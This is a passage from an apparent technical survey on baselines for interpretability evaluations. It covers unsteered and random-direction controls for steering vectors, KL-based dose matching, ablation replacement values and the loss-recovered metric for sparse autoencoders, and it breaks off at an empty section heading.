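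The SAE's feature labels come from an automatic procedure that tends to describe single words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the SAE's low score. But when they used the labelled training examples to choose a feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 and the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

The harmonic mean gives 0 to a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 1.33 out of 2. AxBench therefore largely avoids the problem in RAVEL. However, it does not report a score for the unsteered model, and some of its scores are low enough for this to matter. A fluent, relevant response that expresses the concept weakly (1, 2 and 2) has a harmonic mean of 1.5. If one in ten unsteered responses scored this and the rest scored 0, the unsteered model would average 0.15, close to the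 SAE's 0.165. The true figure could be much lower, since many of the concepts are narrow. We need that figure to judge whether SAE features steer at all on this benchmark, but not to compare them with prompting.

### Net scores, thresholds and unsteered models

Several benchmarks build the unedited model into the score. An earlier description of SAEBench, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), gives the formulas for three such tests. One starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when it should identify a person's profession. The researchers remove the SAE features related to gender and compute

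(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession − accuracy before)

This is the floor-corrected score with no edit as the floor. A second test removes the features for one class and compares the effect on that class's probe with the average effect on the probes for other classes. Removing nothing and damaging all probes equally both give 0.

The unlearning test makes preservation a condition instead of adding it to the score. The goal is for a model to fail questions about dangerous biology while still answering others, for example on geography. Karvonen and colleagues use only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options. They discard every setting that lowers accuracy on the harmless questions to 99% or less, then report the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions among the remaining settings.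 An unedited model meets the condition but gets no credit for it. The disadvantage is that the cutoff is sharp, so a tiny difference in accuracy can exclude an otherwise excellent edit.

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) scores attempts to make an image generator forget what a celebrity looks like. The score is the amount of erasure minus the damage to similar people and generic prompts, so leaving the model unedited should score 0. The paper's own method scored 0.296, while an established method called SLD scored 0.003, about the same as not editing. Another method scored −0.077 on a version of the score based on face recognition, so by that measure it caused more damage than erasure. When the paper's own method was restricted to five SAE features, it scored 0.000 at most settings, probably because it barely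 edited anything.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes an unsteered model. It tests steering on instruction following, reasoning, safety and tool use, and measures whether the model still completes the underlying task. Steering improved some measures over the unsteered model, but prompting did better than every steering method on instruction following and follow-up success in all three models. In Qwen3-8B, scoring only the first decision, whether to call a tool, ask for clarification or decline, would have put one steering method slightly ahead of prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but that method did much worse at the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%).

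Preservation matters in its own right, so papers should report it separately from the success of the edit. An average of the two can be 0.5 for either an untouched model or a ruined one, and users need to know which they have. It is still reasonable to give some credit to a method that changes nothing. An edit that removes dangerous biology knowledge but ruins a model's medical advice may well be worse than no edit, and a score should reflect that. On this view, doing nothing should beat replacing the whole activation in RAVEL, as it does.

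A net score has the same weakness in a milder form. Shivam and colleagues compared their method with a version that edits the activations directly, without an SAE. The direct version had a slightly better net score (0.391 compared with 0.381), but it changed the faces of similar people more (their similarity to the originals was 0.722, compared with 0.848). Someone who mainly wants to leave other people's faces unchanged would choose the SAE version despite its lower net score. Any single score fixes the relative weight of change and damage, and Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge their eight metrics because the weights would be arbitrary. Huang and colleagues publish separate cause and isolation scores for every attribute. If the unedited model's scores were listed too, readers could apply whatever weights they need.

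### The same problem in other fields

Text simplification programs rewrite sentences in plainer language. Researchers long scored the results with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with human-written references. A good simplification keeps most of the original words, so copying the sentence unchanged gets a high score. *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification* (Xu, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) proposed SARI, a metric that also compares the output with the input. It averages separate scores for the words a program adds, keeps and deletes. When the references both add and delete words, copying earns credit only for keeping, so it can get at most a third of the maximum score. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) found that BLEU often correlates negatively with human ratings of simplicity.

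Biologists have a similar problem when they predict how a cell responds to switching genes on or off. Most other genes barely react, so a prediction of no change is already close to the truth. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five large models pretrained on single-cell data and two other deep-learning models. For pairs of genes activated together, adding the two separately measured effects gave a lower error than any of the seven models. This additive baseline cannot predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but none of the models identified interactions better than the no-change baseline did. For genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, no model consistently beat the average response or a simple linear model.

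## Random directions as a test of steering vectors

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one shows whether a steering vector has an effect, but adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Researchers usually control for this by adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer, which is a sensible first test but easier to pass than it looks.

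### Random directions are nearly at right angles to everything

Suppose we rotate the axes of activation space so that the first one points along the real steering vector. The steering vector's cosine with a random unit vector is then the first coordinate of that unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

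In a model with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the steering vector has a standard deviation of 0.014. A cosine of 0.3 would be more than 20 standard deviations from the mean, so even a very large number of random draws would not include a direction that slightly resembles the steering vector. If the steering vector outperforms these draws, that shows it works better than directions nearly orthogonal to it.

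Isotropic random directions also ignore that real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this once made SAEs look worse than they were. Replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and researchers described the errors as pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a different baseline, the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving along these differences usually changed the predictions by about as much as the SAE errors did, though the match varied between layers.

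They also found a flaw in an earlier attempt to improve the null by pushing an activation x towards another activation y. The direction y − x contains −x, so the push partly erases the original activation. Pushing along y − x changed the predictions more than pushing along the difference between two unrelated activations did.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, make the null even more like a steering vector by averaging the differences between 30 randomly chosen pairs of real activations. A contrastive steering vector is computed the same way, except that the two texts in each pair differ in one concept.

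### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned activations towards various directions without changing the activations' length, and the model's output responded up to about 70 times as strongly to the most responsive direction as to the least.

They measured this response by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before the push (p) with those after it (q):

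KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all tokens y. The divergence is 0 if the push doesn't change the prediction. If a model splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the push changes the split to about 71–29, the divergence is 0.1.

For small pushes, a formula shows how the divergence depends on direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it as follows. A language model multiplies its final activation λ by a vector w for each token y to get that token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The probability is

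p(y) = exp(w · λ − A(λ))

where A(λ) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · λ) over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a push changes λ by Δ, substituting these probabilities into the definition of KL gives

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ) · Δ

The last two terms cancel the constant and linear parts of A(λ + Δ), leaving ½ΔᵀHΔ for small Δ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of A, which equals the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current prediction. For example, a push that raises the logits of all tokens equally makes this expression zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

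Steering usually happens at an earlier layer. A small push δ there changes the final activation by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = JᵀHJ

F is the local Fisher information matrix. If a researcher adds the vector v with strength c, the dose is κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv. To give every vector the same dose, the researcher has to set c to √(2κ / vᵀFv). A behaviour score with gradient g then changes by roughly

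Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

Matching the dose therefore fixes the total disturbance, and vectors differ only in how much of it goes into the behaviour.

This correction can be large. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the matrix had an effective rank of only 2–17% of the number of dimensions, depending on the layer. Suppose for simplicity that the output responds equally to 5% of the dimensions and not at all to the rest. A random vector then has on average 5% of its squared length in the responsive dimensions, so its KL is a twentieth of that of an equally long vector entirely within them. It would have to be √20, or about 4.5, times as long to produce the same KL. Steering vectors are averages of real activation differences, which tend to lie in more responsive directions, so comparing them with random vectors of equal length usually favours the steering vectors.

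The formula is an approximation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a model to mixtures of two directions, in which an exponent of 2 corresponds to a quadratic response. They measured exponents of about 2 for random directions and 2.3 for contrastive ones. At 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. Researchers can avoid the approximation by measuring the KL divergence and adjusting c until the divergence reaches the target.

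Researchers match the doses of the real vector and the random directions by off-target KL, the average divergence on unrelated prompts. If they measured the dose on the behaviour they want to change, they would penalize the real vector for changing it.

### 960 interventions at one dose

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, applied this procedure to Qwen3-14B with a steering vector for anti-sycophancy, a tendency to hold to the truth when the user is wrong. They built the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between two opposed answers over many pairs. They added the vector at layer 28 and measured how much the difference between the two answers' logits changed.

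For every direction, they searched for the strength that gave an off-target KL of 0.09 to 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at its effect on the behaviour. They drew 320 directions from each of three null families:

- Isotropic directions are uniformly random.
- Principal-component directions are random mixtures of the top eight principal components.
- Sign-randomized directions use the same pairs as the real vector but flip the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half. This is a construction-matched null.

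The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The table compares this with the null families and gives the cosines between the null directions and the real vector.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
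| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a p-value threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the average effect beat the first two families but not the third. It narrowly failed against the third, where two exceedances instead of four would have given a p-value of 0.0093. Their first attempt used only 100 draws per family and could not have passed, since the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.03.

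The full test also required the vector to work reliably on individual questions. Its seventh-worst effect out of 128 had to beat the corresponding effect of the null directions. That effect was −1.5, which failed against all three families of null directions. Luo and colleagues do not know how often this part of the test would detect a reliable vector, so they treat the result as a failure to establish reliability, not as proof that the vector is unreliable.

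### How the effect depends on cosine

Luo and colleagues had stored the random seed, so they could later regenerate all 960 directions and sort them by their cosine similarity with the real steering vector.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
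| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

The isotropic directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect of 4.23. If the score responded linearly, opposite draws would cancel and this average would be zero. Steering at this dose therefore typically raised the anti-sycophancy score somewhat, whatever the direction. The real vector's effect depends much more on its sign. Reversing it gave −3.90, so the part that does not change with the sign is only (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or 0.17.

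The steering vector's effect exceeds the average effect of isotropic random directions by 3.11, which is good evidence that direction matters. It is weaker evidence that the steering vector's exact direction matters, because directions with a cosine similarity to it of only 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) produced nearly three quarters of the effect.

Dose matching may explain part of this. Suppose a direction is the sum of 0.3 times the real vector and 0.95 times a vector that doesn't affect the output. This direction changes the output so little that dose matching makes it more than three times as long, which restores the real vector's full contribution. Matching by length instead would leave only 30% of that contribution. The same steering vector can therefore look nearly unique when the controls are matched by length and easily replaceable when they are matched by dose.

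The table also mixes the three families, which differ in more than their cosines. The directions with cosines near 0.3 all come from the two families based on real activations. Within families, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 for sign-randomized directions, 0.84 for principal-component directions, and 0.16 for isotropic directions, whose cosines barely vary.

### Why scrambling the signs leaves so much behind

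Flipping half the signs might seem to remove the concept from the vector. On average it does, but each individual draw keeps a random amount of it. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, let u be the real vector scaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the part of the difference that lies along u. With random signs εᵢ, the scrambled vector is

(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

Its component along u has a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the square root of the mean square. Its total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

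A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

If all the pairs differed along exactly the same line, A would be 1, and every scrambled vector would point in the same or the opposite direction as the real one. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Using more pairs would not help, because they make the scrambled average shorter but the researcher then scales it back up. With 128 pairs that all have 0.6 of their length along u, the scrambled average is about a seventh as long as the real one before rescaling.

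Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer. It predicted the simulated standard deviations, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, with a correlation of 0.98. All the models came from two related Qwen series, so the values could differ in other models. Anyone with the stored activations can compute A without running the model, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting it with the cosines.

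The test is still valid when the draws have high cosines with the real vector. Its p-value relies on exchangeability, the assumption that if the labels carry no information, the data would be equally likely with the two answers in any pair swapped. The real vector is then one more draw, with a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% however similar the draws are. But the overlap does affect the test's ability to detect a real effect. All four draws that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies of it.

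Luo and colleagues estimated this ability by building directions that had a known cosine with the gradient of the behaviour score. A cosine of 0.20 was enough to exceed the 95th percentile of all three families, but 0.15 was not. The real CAA vector had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, so the test was likely to miss an effect of this kind even if it was genuine. (This check used 100 draws per family and a looser threshold, so the comparison is approximate.)

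Even if the vector had passed the sign-flipping test, that would not have shown that it represents anti-sycophancy. In the pairs used to build it, the truthful answer always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector that only made "No" more likely would also lose its consistent direction under sign flipping.

### Positive controls and mirrored prompts

A failed test means little if nothing can pass it, so Luo and colleagues tried behaviours for which steering should clearly work, using 512 test items and 999 draws per family. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, its average effect was 12.5 and its 26th-worst effect was 7.2. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, none of the three passes held under a conservative check that slightly relaxed the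 exchangeability assumption.

To test what the anti-sycophancy vectors change, Luo and colleagues next wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Vectors that make a model more truthful and vectors that make it contradict people should both improve its answers when the user is wrong, but only the second kind should worsen its answers when the user is right.

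Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four cases, the result that studies of sycophancy normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was correct, by 0.13 to 0.29. This is consistent with a vector that makes the model disagree with the user whether or not the user is right. In the fourth case, Qwen scored on complete answer choices, both scores rose, but accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, so the higher score did not produce more correct answers.

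When three human raters then judged freely written answers, the results for the two models reversed. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of factually correct answers to users who were wrong by 17 percentage points, without a significant loss for users who were right. In Qwen, the share rose by only 1.6 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers cut these answers off at 64 tokens.

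The effect also transferred poorly to new data. Luo and colleagues built new vectors and tests from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. On 1,024 test items, the vector raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen and moved it in the wrong direction in Gemma-3-27B. The result did not replicate in DeepSeek, and accuracy did not improve reliably in any of the three models.

Luo and colleagues observed the relation between cosine and effect for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model, with one way of building the vector. They analysed it only after they knew the test results. They say the most important open question is whether it holds in other settings.

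### A wider study with different averages

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on separate data and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. In each of the 109 resulting settings, Raj compared the vector with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 directions from shuffled labels, and 20 random directions matched by off-target KL.

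The real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three nulls averaged close to zero. The nulls had to average about zero in Raj's design, so this result doesn't contradict the 26.5% in the Qwen3-14B experiment. Linear effects cancel, as before. Raj also steered each behaviour both up and down, counting a rise in the score as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down, so a small rise from every random push would mostly cancel too.

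A more informative measure is how often the real vector beats almost all of its own random draws. The next table gives the share of settings in which it exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each null. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Model | Equal length | Equal off-target KL | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 84% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 80% | 70% |
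| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 83% | 79% |
| All 109 settings | 96% | 84% | 72% |

Consistent with the theory, the equal-length null is the easiest to beat, the dose-matched null is harder, and the shuffled-label null is the hardest in three of the four models. Each comparison is rough because, with only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest draw. In Mistral, Raj also could not find a matching dose for 18% of the KL-matched directions, which may have removed the least effective directions from the comparison.

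In most settings, the real vectors had much larger effects than random ones, across a wider range of behaviours and models than the anti-sycophancy result covers. Raj adds that a direction can have a specific effect without being the only one that represents the behaviour.

### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector would be unique if no other direction had the same effect on the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is never the case. Their proof uses the linear approximation, in which steering with v changes the output logits by αJv, where α is the steering strength and J is now the Jacobian from activations to logits. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

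J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a vector with the same effect as v, and the new vector's cosine with v can be arbitrarily small. No experiment on the model's outputs can determine which of these vectors is the "real" direction.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt. The Jacobian is different for each prompt, so a direction that has no effect on a sentence about cooking may affect one about law. The proof does not show that the same v₀ works for every prompt. It is more plausible that many directions have very little effect on most prompts, and the low effective ranks in GPT-2 support this weaker claim.

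Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments show less than they seem to. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. The trait scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But the random vector had length 1, and the steering vector was not scaled to match. If the steering vector had length 10, adding the random vector would turn it by only about 6 degrees. Both sets of scores also came from steered models, so they would be close even if neither the original vector nor the combined one had much effect.

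In another test, the added vector v₀ was as long as the steering vector v. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far v₀ moved the logits, and divided this by the distance between the logits under v and under a separate random vector. The ratios were 0.47 to 0.73. They took this as evidence that directions orthogonal to v are less disruptive than random ones. But a linear model would give almost the same result, a ratio of 1/√2 or 0.71, because v is one length away from v + v₀ and √2 lengths away from an unrelated vector of equal length. In Qwen, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Adding v₀ also moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had, so it had a large effect.

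Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions are inert by counting those in which activations varied over 200 prompts, and found between 57 and 139. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so in any model with a 4,096-dimensional space, this method would find no variation in at least 95% of the dimensions. Steering along a direction can also affect the output even if activations do not normally vary in that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect on the output.

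Building steering vectors for the same behaviour in different ways gives better evidence against uniqueness. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt on 36 datasets about assistant behaviour, using Llama 2 7B. The resulting vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests that they share a component that produces the steering effect.

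Vectors with similar effects can be orthogonal to one another. A vector of length 7 makes the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code. Starting from this vector, an optimizer found about 800 others, all orthogonal to it and to each other, that had much the same effect on one prompt. These vectors were much longer, at around 20, and stopped working when scaled down to length 7.

A single "code direction" could explain why 800 orthogonal vectors produce code only if a small component along that direction is enough. The squared cosines between orthogonal vectors and any one line add up to at most 1, so 800 of them have a typical cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. At length 20, that is a component of 0.7 along the line. A random vector of length 20 in this model's 2,048 dimensions has a typical component of 0.44, and roughly one in twenty would reach 0.7 with the right sign. If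 the explanation is right, random vectors of length 20 should therefore sometimes produce code, which would be easy to test. Otherwise, the model must have several separate routes to the same behaviour.

At lengths where learned vectors have a strong effect, random vectors often only reword the model's answer, even though infinitely many vectors can have the same effect as a steering vector v. The equivalent vectors in the proof all consist of v plus a component that does not change its effect. A random vector of the same length as v typically has a component along v only about 1/√d as long, so a random draw has almost no chance of finding an equivalent vector.

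### Specific effects and the concepts they carry

If a steering vector outperforms random directions applied at the same strength, then its direction matters and general disruption does not explain its effect. Showing that the vector carries a particular concept requires comparison vectors that share more of its properties than random directions do.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example where the result depends on the choice of comparison. They used function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The test prompts contained examples with mismatched answers, and steering had to restore the correct behaviour. They scored each vector by dividing its gain by the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at all remaining layers.

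For translation from English to Spanish in Llama, the function vector scored 0.82. Four other vectors of the same length, one of them random, scored between −0.32 and 0.09, so the effect was specific to the function vector. For changing verbs into the past tense in Qwen, the function vector scored 0.54 and a random vector 0.18. Three other vectors built from real activations scored between 0.61 and 0.67, which a test with only the random control would have missed. Two of them came from the same verb task, so their success is not surprising. The third was the function vector for a different task, and it restored the past tense at least as well as the past-tense function vector did.

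Even the specific vector in Llama did not reproduce what the model normally does. It was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and mismatched prompts, and the Qwen vector was 77 times as long. When Shih and colleagues scaled the vectors down to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.02 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. They had selected one task and layer per model for a strong steering effect, so these numbers do not show how common the problem is.

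A vector can also have a larger effect than random directions without steering what it was meant to steer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of five random vectors of equal length from that of a CAA vector. The standardized difference was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and 0.00 with the encoding reversed. A vector that steered only the meaning of the answer would have worked with both encodings, so much of the 4.94 seems to depend on how the answers were labelled.

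Reversing the vector is another simple check, and it can reveal effects that do not depend on the direction's meaning. Raj had a language model rate freely written answers on a scale from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 when steering down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering up, which is the expected order. The average hallucination score, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 when steering in either direction, although the same vectors had worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions.

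## What an ablation should be compared with

Unlike steering, which tests a direction by adding it, ablation tests a part of the network by removing it. When a researcher removes an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions, the later layers still need some vector in place of its output. The choice of that vector affects how important the head appears.

### What to put in place of the missing part

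Researchers mostly use one of four replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model least, found by gradient descent. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed it.

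The shared-mean model of anisotropy treats an activation as a shared mean m plus an input-specific part with variance σ². Mean ablation moves the activation by an average squared distance of σ². Resampling moves it by 2σ², because it removes one input-specific part and adds an unrelated one. Zero ablation moves it by ‖m‖² + σ². When the cosine between random pairs of activations is 0.95, these distances are 5%, 10% and 100% of the average squared length. Most of what zero ablation removes is then the same for every input, and training has made later layers depend on it.

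Li and Janson divide the resulting damage into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of something false, such as the wrong name or a value that later layers never received in training. All four replacements ignore the current input, so they delete the same information and differ only in how much they spoof. The best constant can never do worse than the others, including a randomly drawn value, whose average loss is an average over constants and so cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

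They measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went home, Paul gave the keys to" and should answer "Anna". The last column compares each method's ranking of the parts with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names.

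| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

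Zero can also be an extreme value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement on a scale where 1 is the part's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. If a part has the value a on one prompt and a′ on its opposite, replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

Suppose a neuron has the value 9 for true statements and 11 for false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement gives a dose of 2 × 10 / 2, or 10. The researcher meant to silence the neuron but has made every statement look extremely true. Replacing the neuron's value with the mean, 10, gives a dose of 0.

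Optimal ablation gives zero importance to a part that adds the same useful vector on every input, because a constant can replace it. Whether that is right depends on the claim being tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation but is essential under zero ablation. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation result as ground truth, which lowered the scores of three search algorithms that used resampling. After adapting two of the algorithms to work on connections, Miller and colleagues scored all three against the resample-ablation result, and all three got perfect scores.

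### The same part, patched in different ways

Many studies run the experiment in reverse. They corrupt the prompt, restore one component's original activation, and measure how far this recovers the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared corrupting a landmark's embedding with random noise to replacing the landmark with another, for example the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

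In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the feed-forward blocks around layer 16, which earlier work had taken to be where the model recalls facts. With the swap, the peak was two to five times lower. On some arithmetic tasks, however, the swap gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On normal IOI sentences, the heads that copy the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap they attend just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they split their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that guide them recovered all of the preference for the correct name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only half of it after noise (0.49). When Li and Janson corrupted prompts with an optimal constant instead of noise, the results were more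 localized. The most important window of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% under noise, while recovery from some middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

The choice of metric can also hide a component's effect. One attention head in GPT-2 small is known to work against the correct name. After the swap, the model gives that name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head can lower the probability by at most 0.03. Restoring it lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to meet the detection threshold. The logit difference between the two names has no such lower limit, and the head was detected using it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and logit differences where possible.

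Ablation code can also remove the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited a program that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output. The block has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the slice contains a bit of all of them. The program's importance scores correlated at 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

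### Loss recovered

To evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers often put its reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They convert the result to a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss under ablation − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss under ablation − original loss)

This is the floor-corrected score with ablation as the floor. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it with zero ablation, so an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. But zeroing the whole residual stream damages the model so much that almost anything looks good by comparison.

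The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. The original loss is 3.0, zero ablation raises it to 13.0, and mean ablation raises it to 8.0. A third possible floor, a reconstruction that preserves only the current token, has a loss of 5.5.

| Reconstruction | Loss | Score, zero as floor | Score, mean as floor | Score, current token as floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good SAE | 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
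| Poor SAE | 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Current token only | 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean activation | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |

When zero ablation is the floor, an SAE that returns the mean for every input recovers half the loss. The poor SAE has three times the excess loss of the good one, yet their scores differ by only 0.10. Mean ablation is a fairer floor, but it is still low for the residual stream, because replacing the stream with any constant leaves the later layers with no information about the text.

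*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) measures how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of a model with an SAE inserted, instead of using ablation as the baseline. With an SAE of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2% when zero ablation was the baseline.

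Both numbers describe the same loss, and the compute figure looks worse partly because language models improve slowly with compute. If the reducible part of the loss scaled as compute to the power −0.05 (an assumed value), a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a reducible loss only 12% higher. The compute figure still measures how much capability users give up, but it requires a series of models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have.

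This may be why zero ablation remains common. According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the SAEBench suite still uses it as the zero point for its loss and KL scores. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered in the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists other scores that SAEBench uses, such as how well a few features predict a text's language.

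Copying the activations also gets a perfect loss-recovered score. Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline that keeps every principal component, which reconstructs activations perfectly but uses about as many features at once as the activation has dimensions. The score therefore means little without the number of active features.

Explained variance takes the mean as its floor, but it can be just as flattering. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If one component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

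(total unexplained share) / (1 − w)

If the first component accounts for 99% of the variance, an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

### Random sets of the same size

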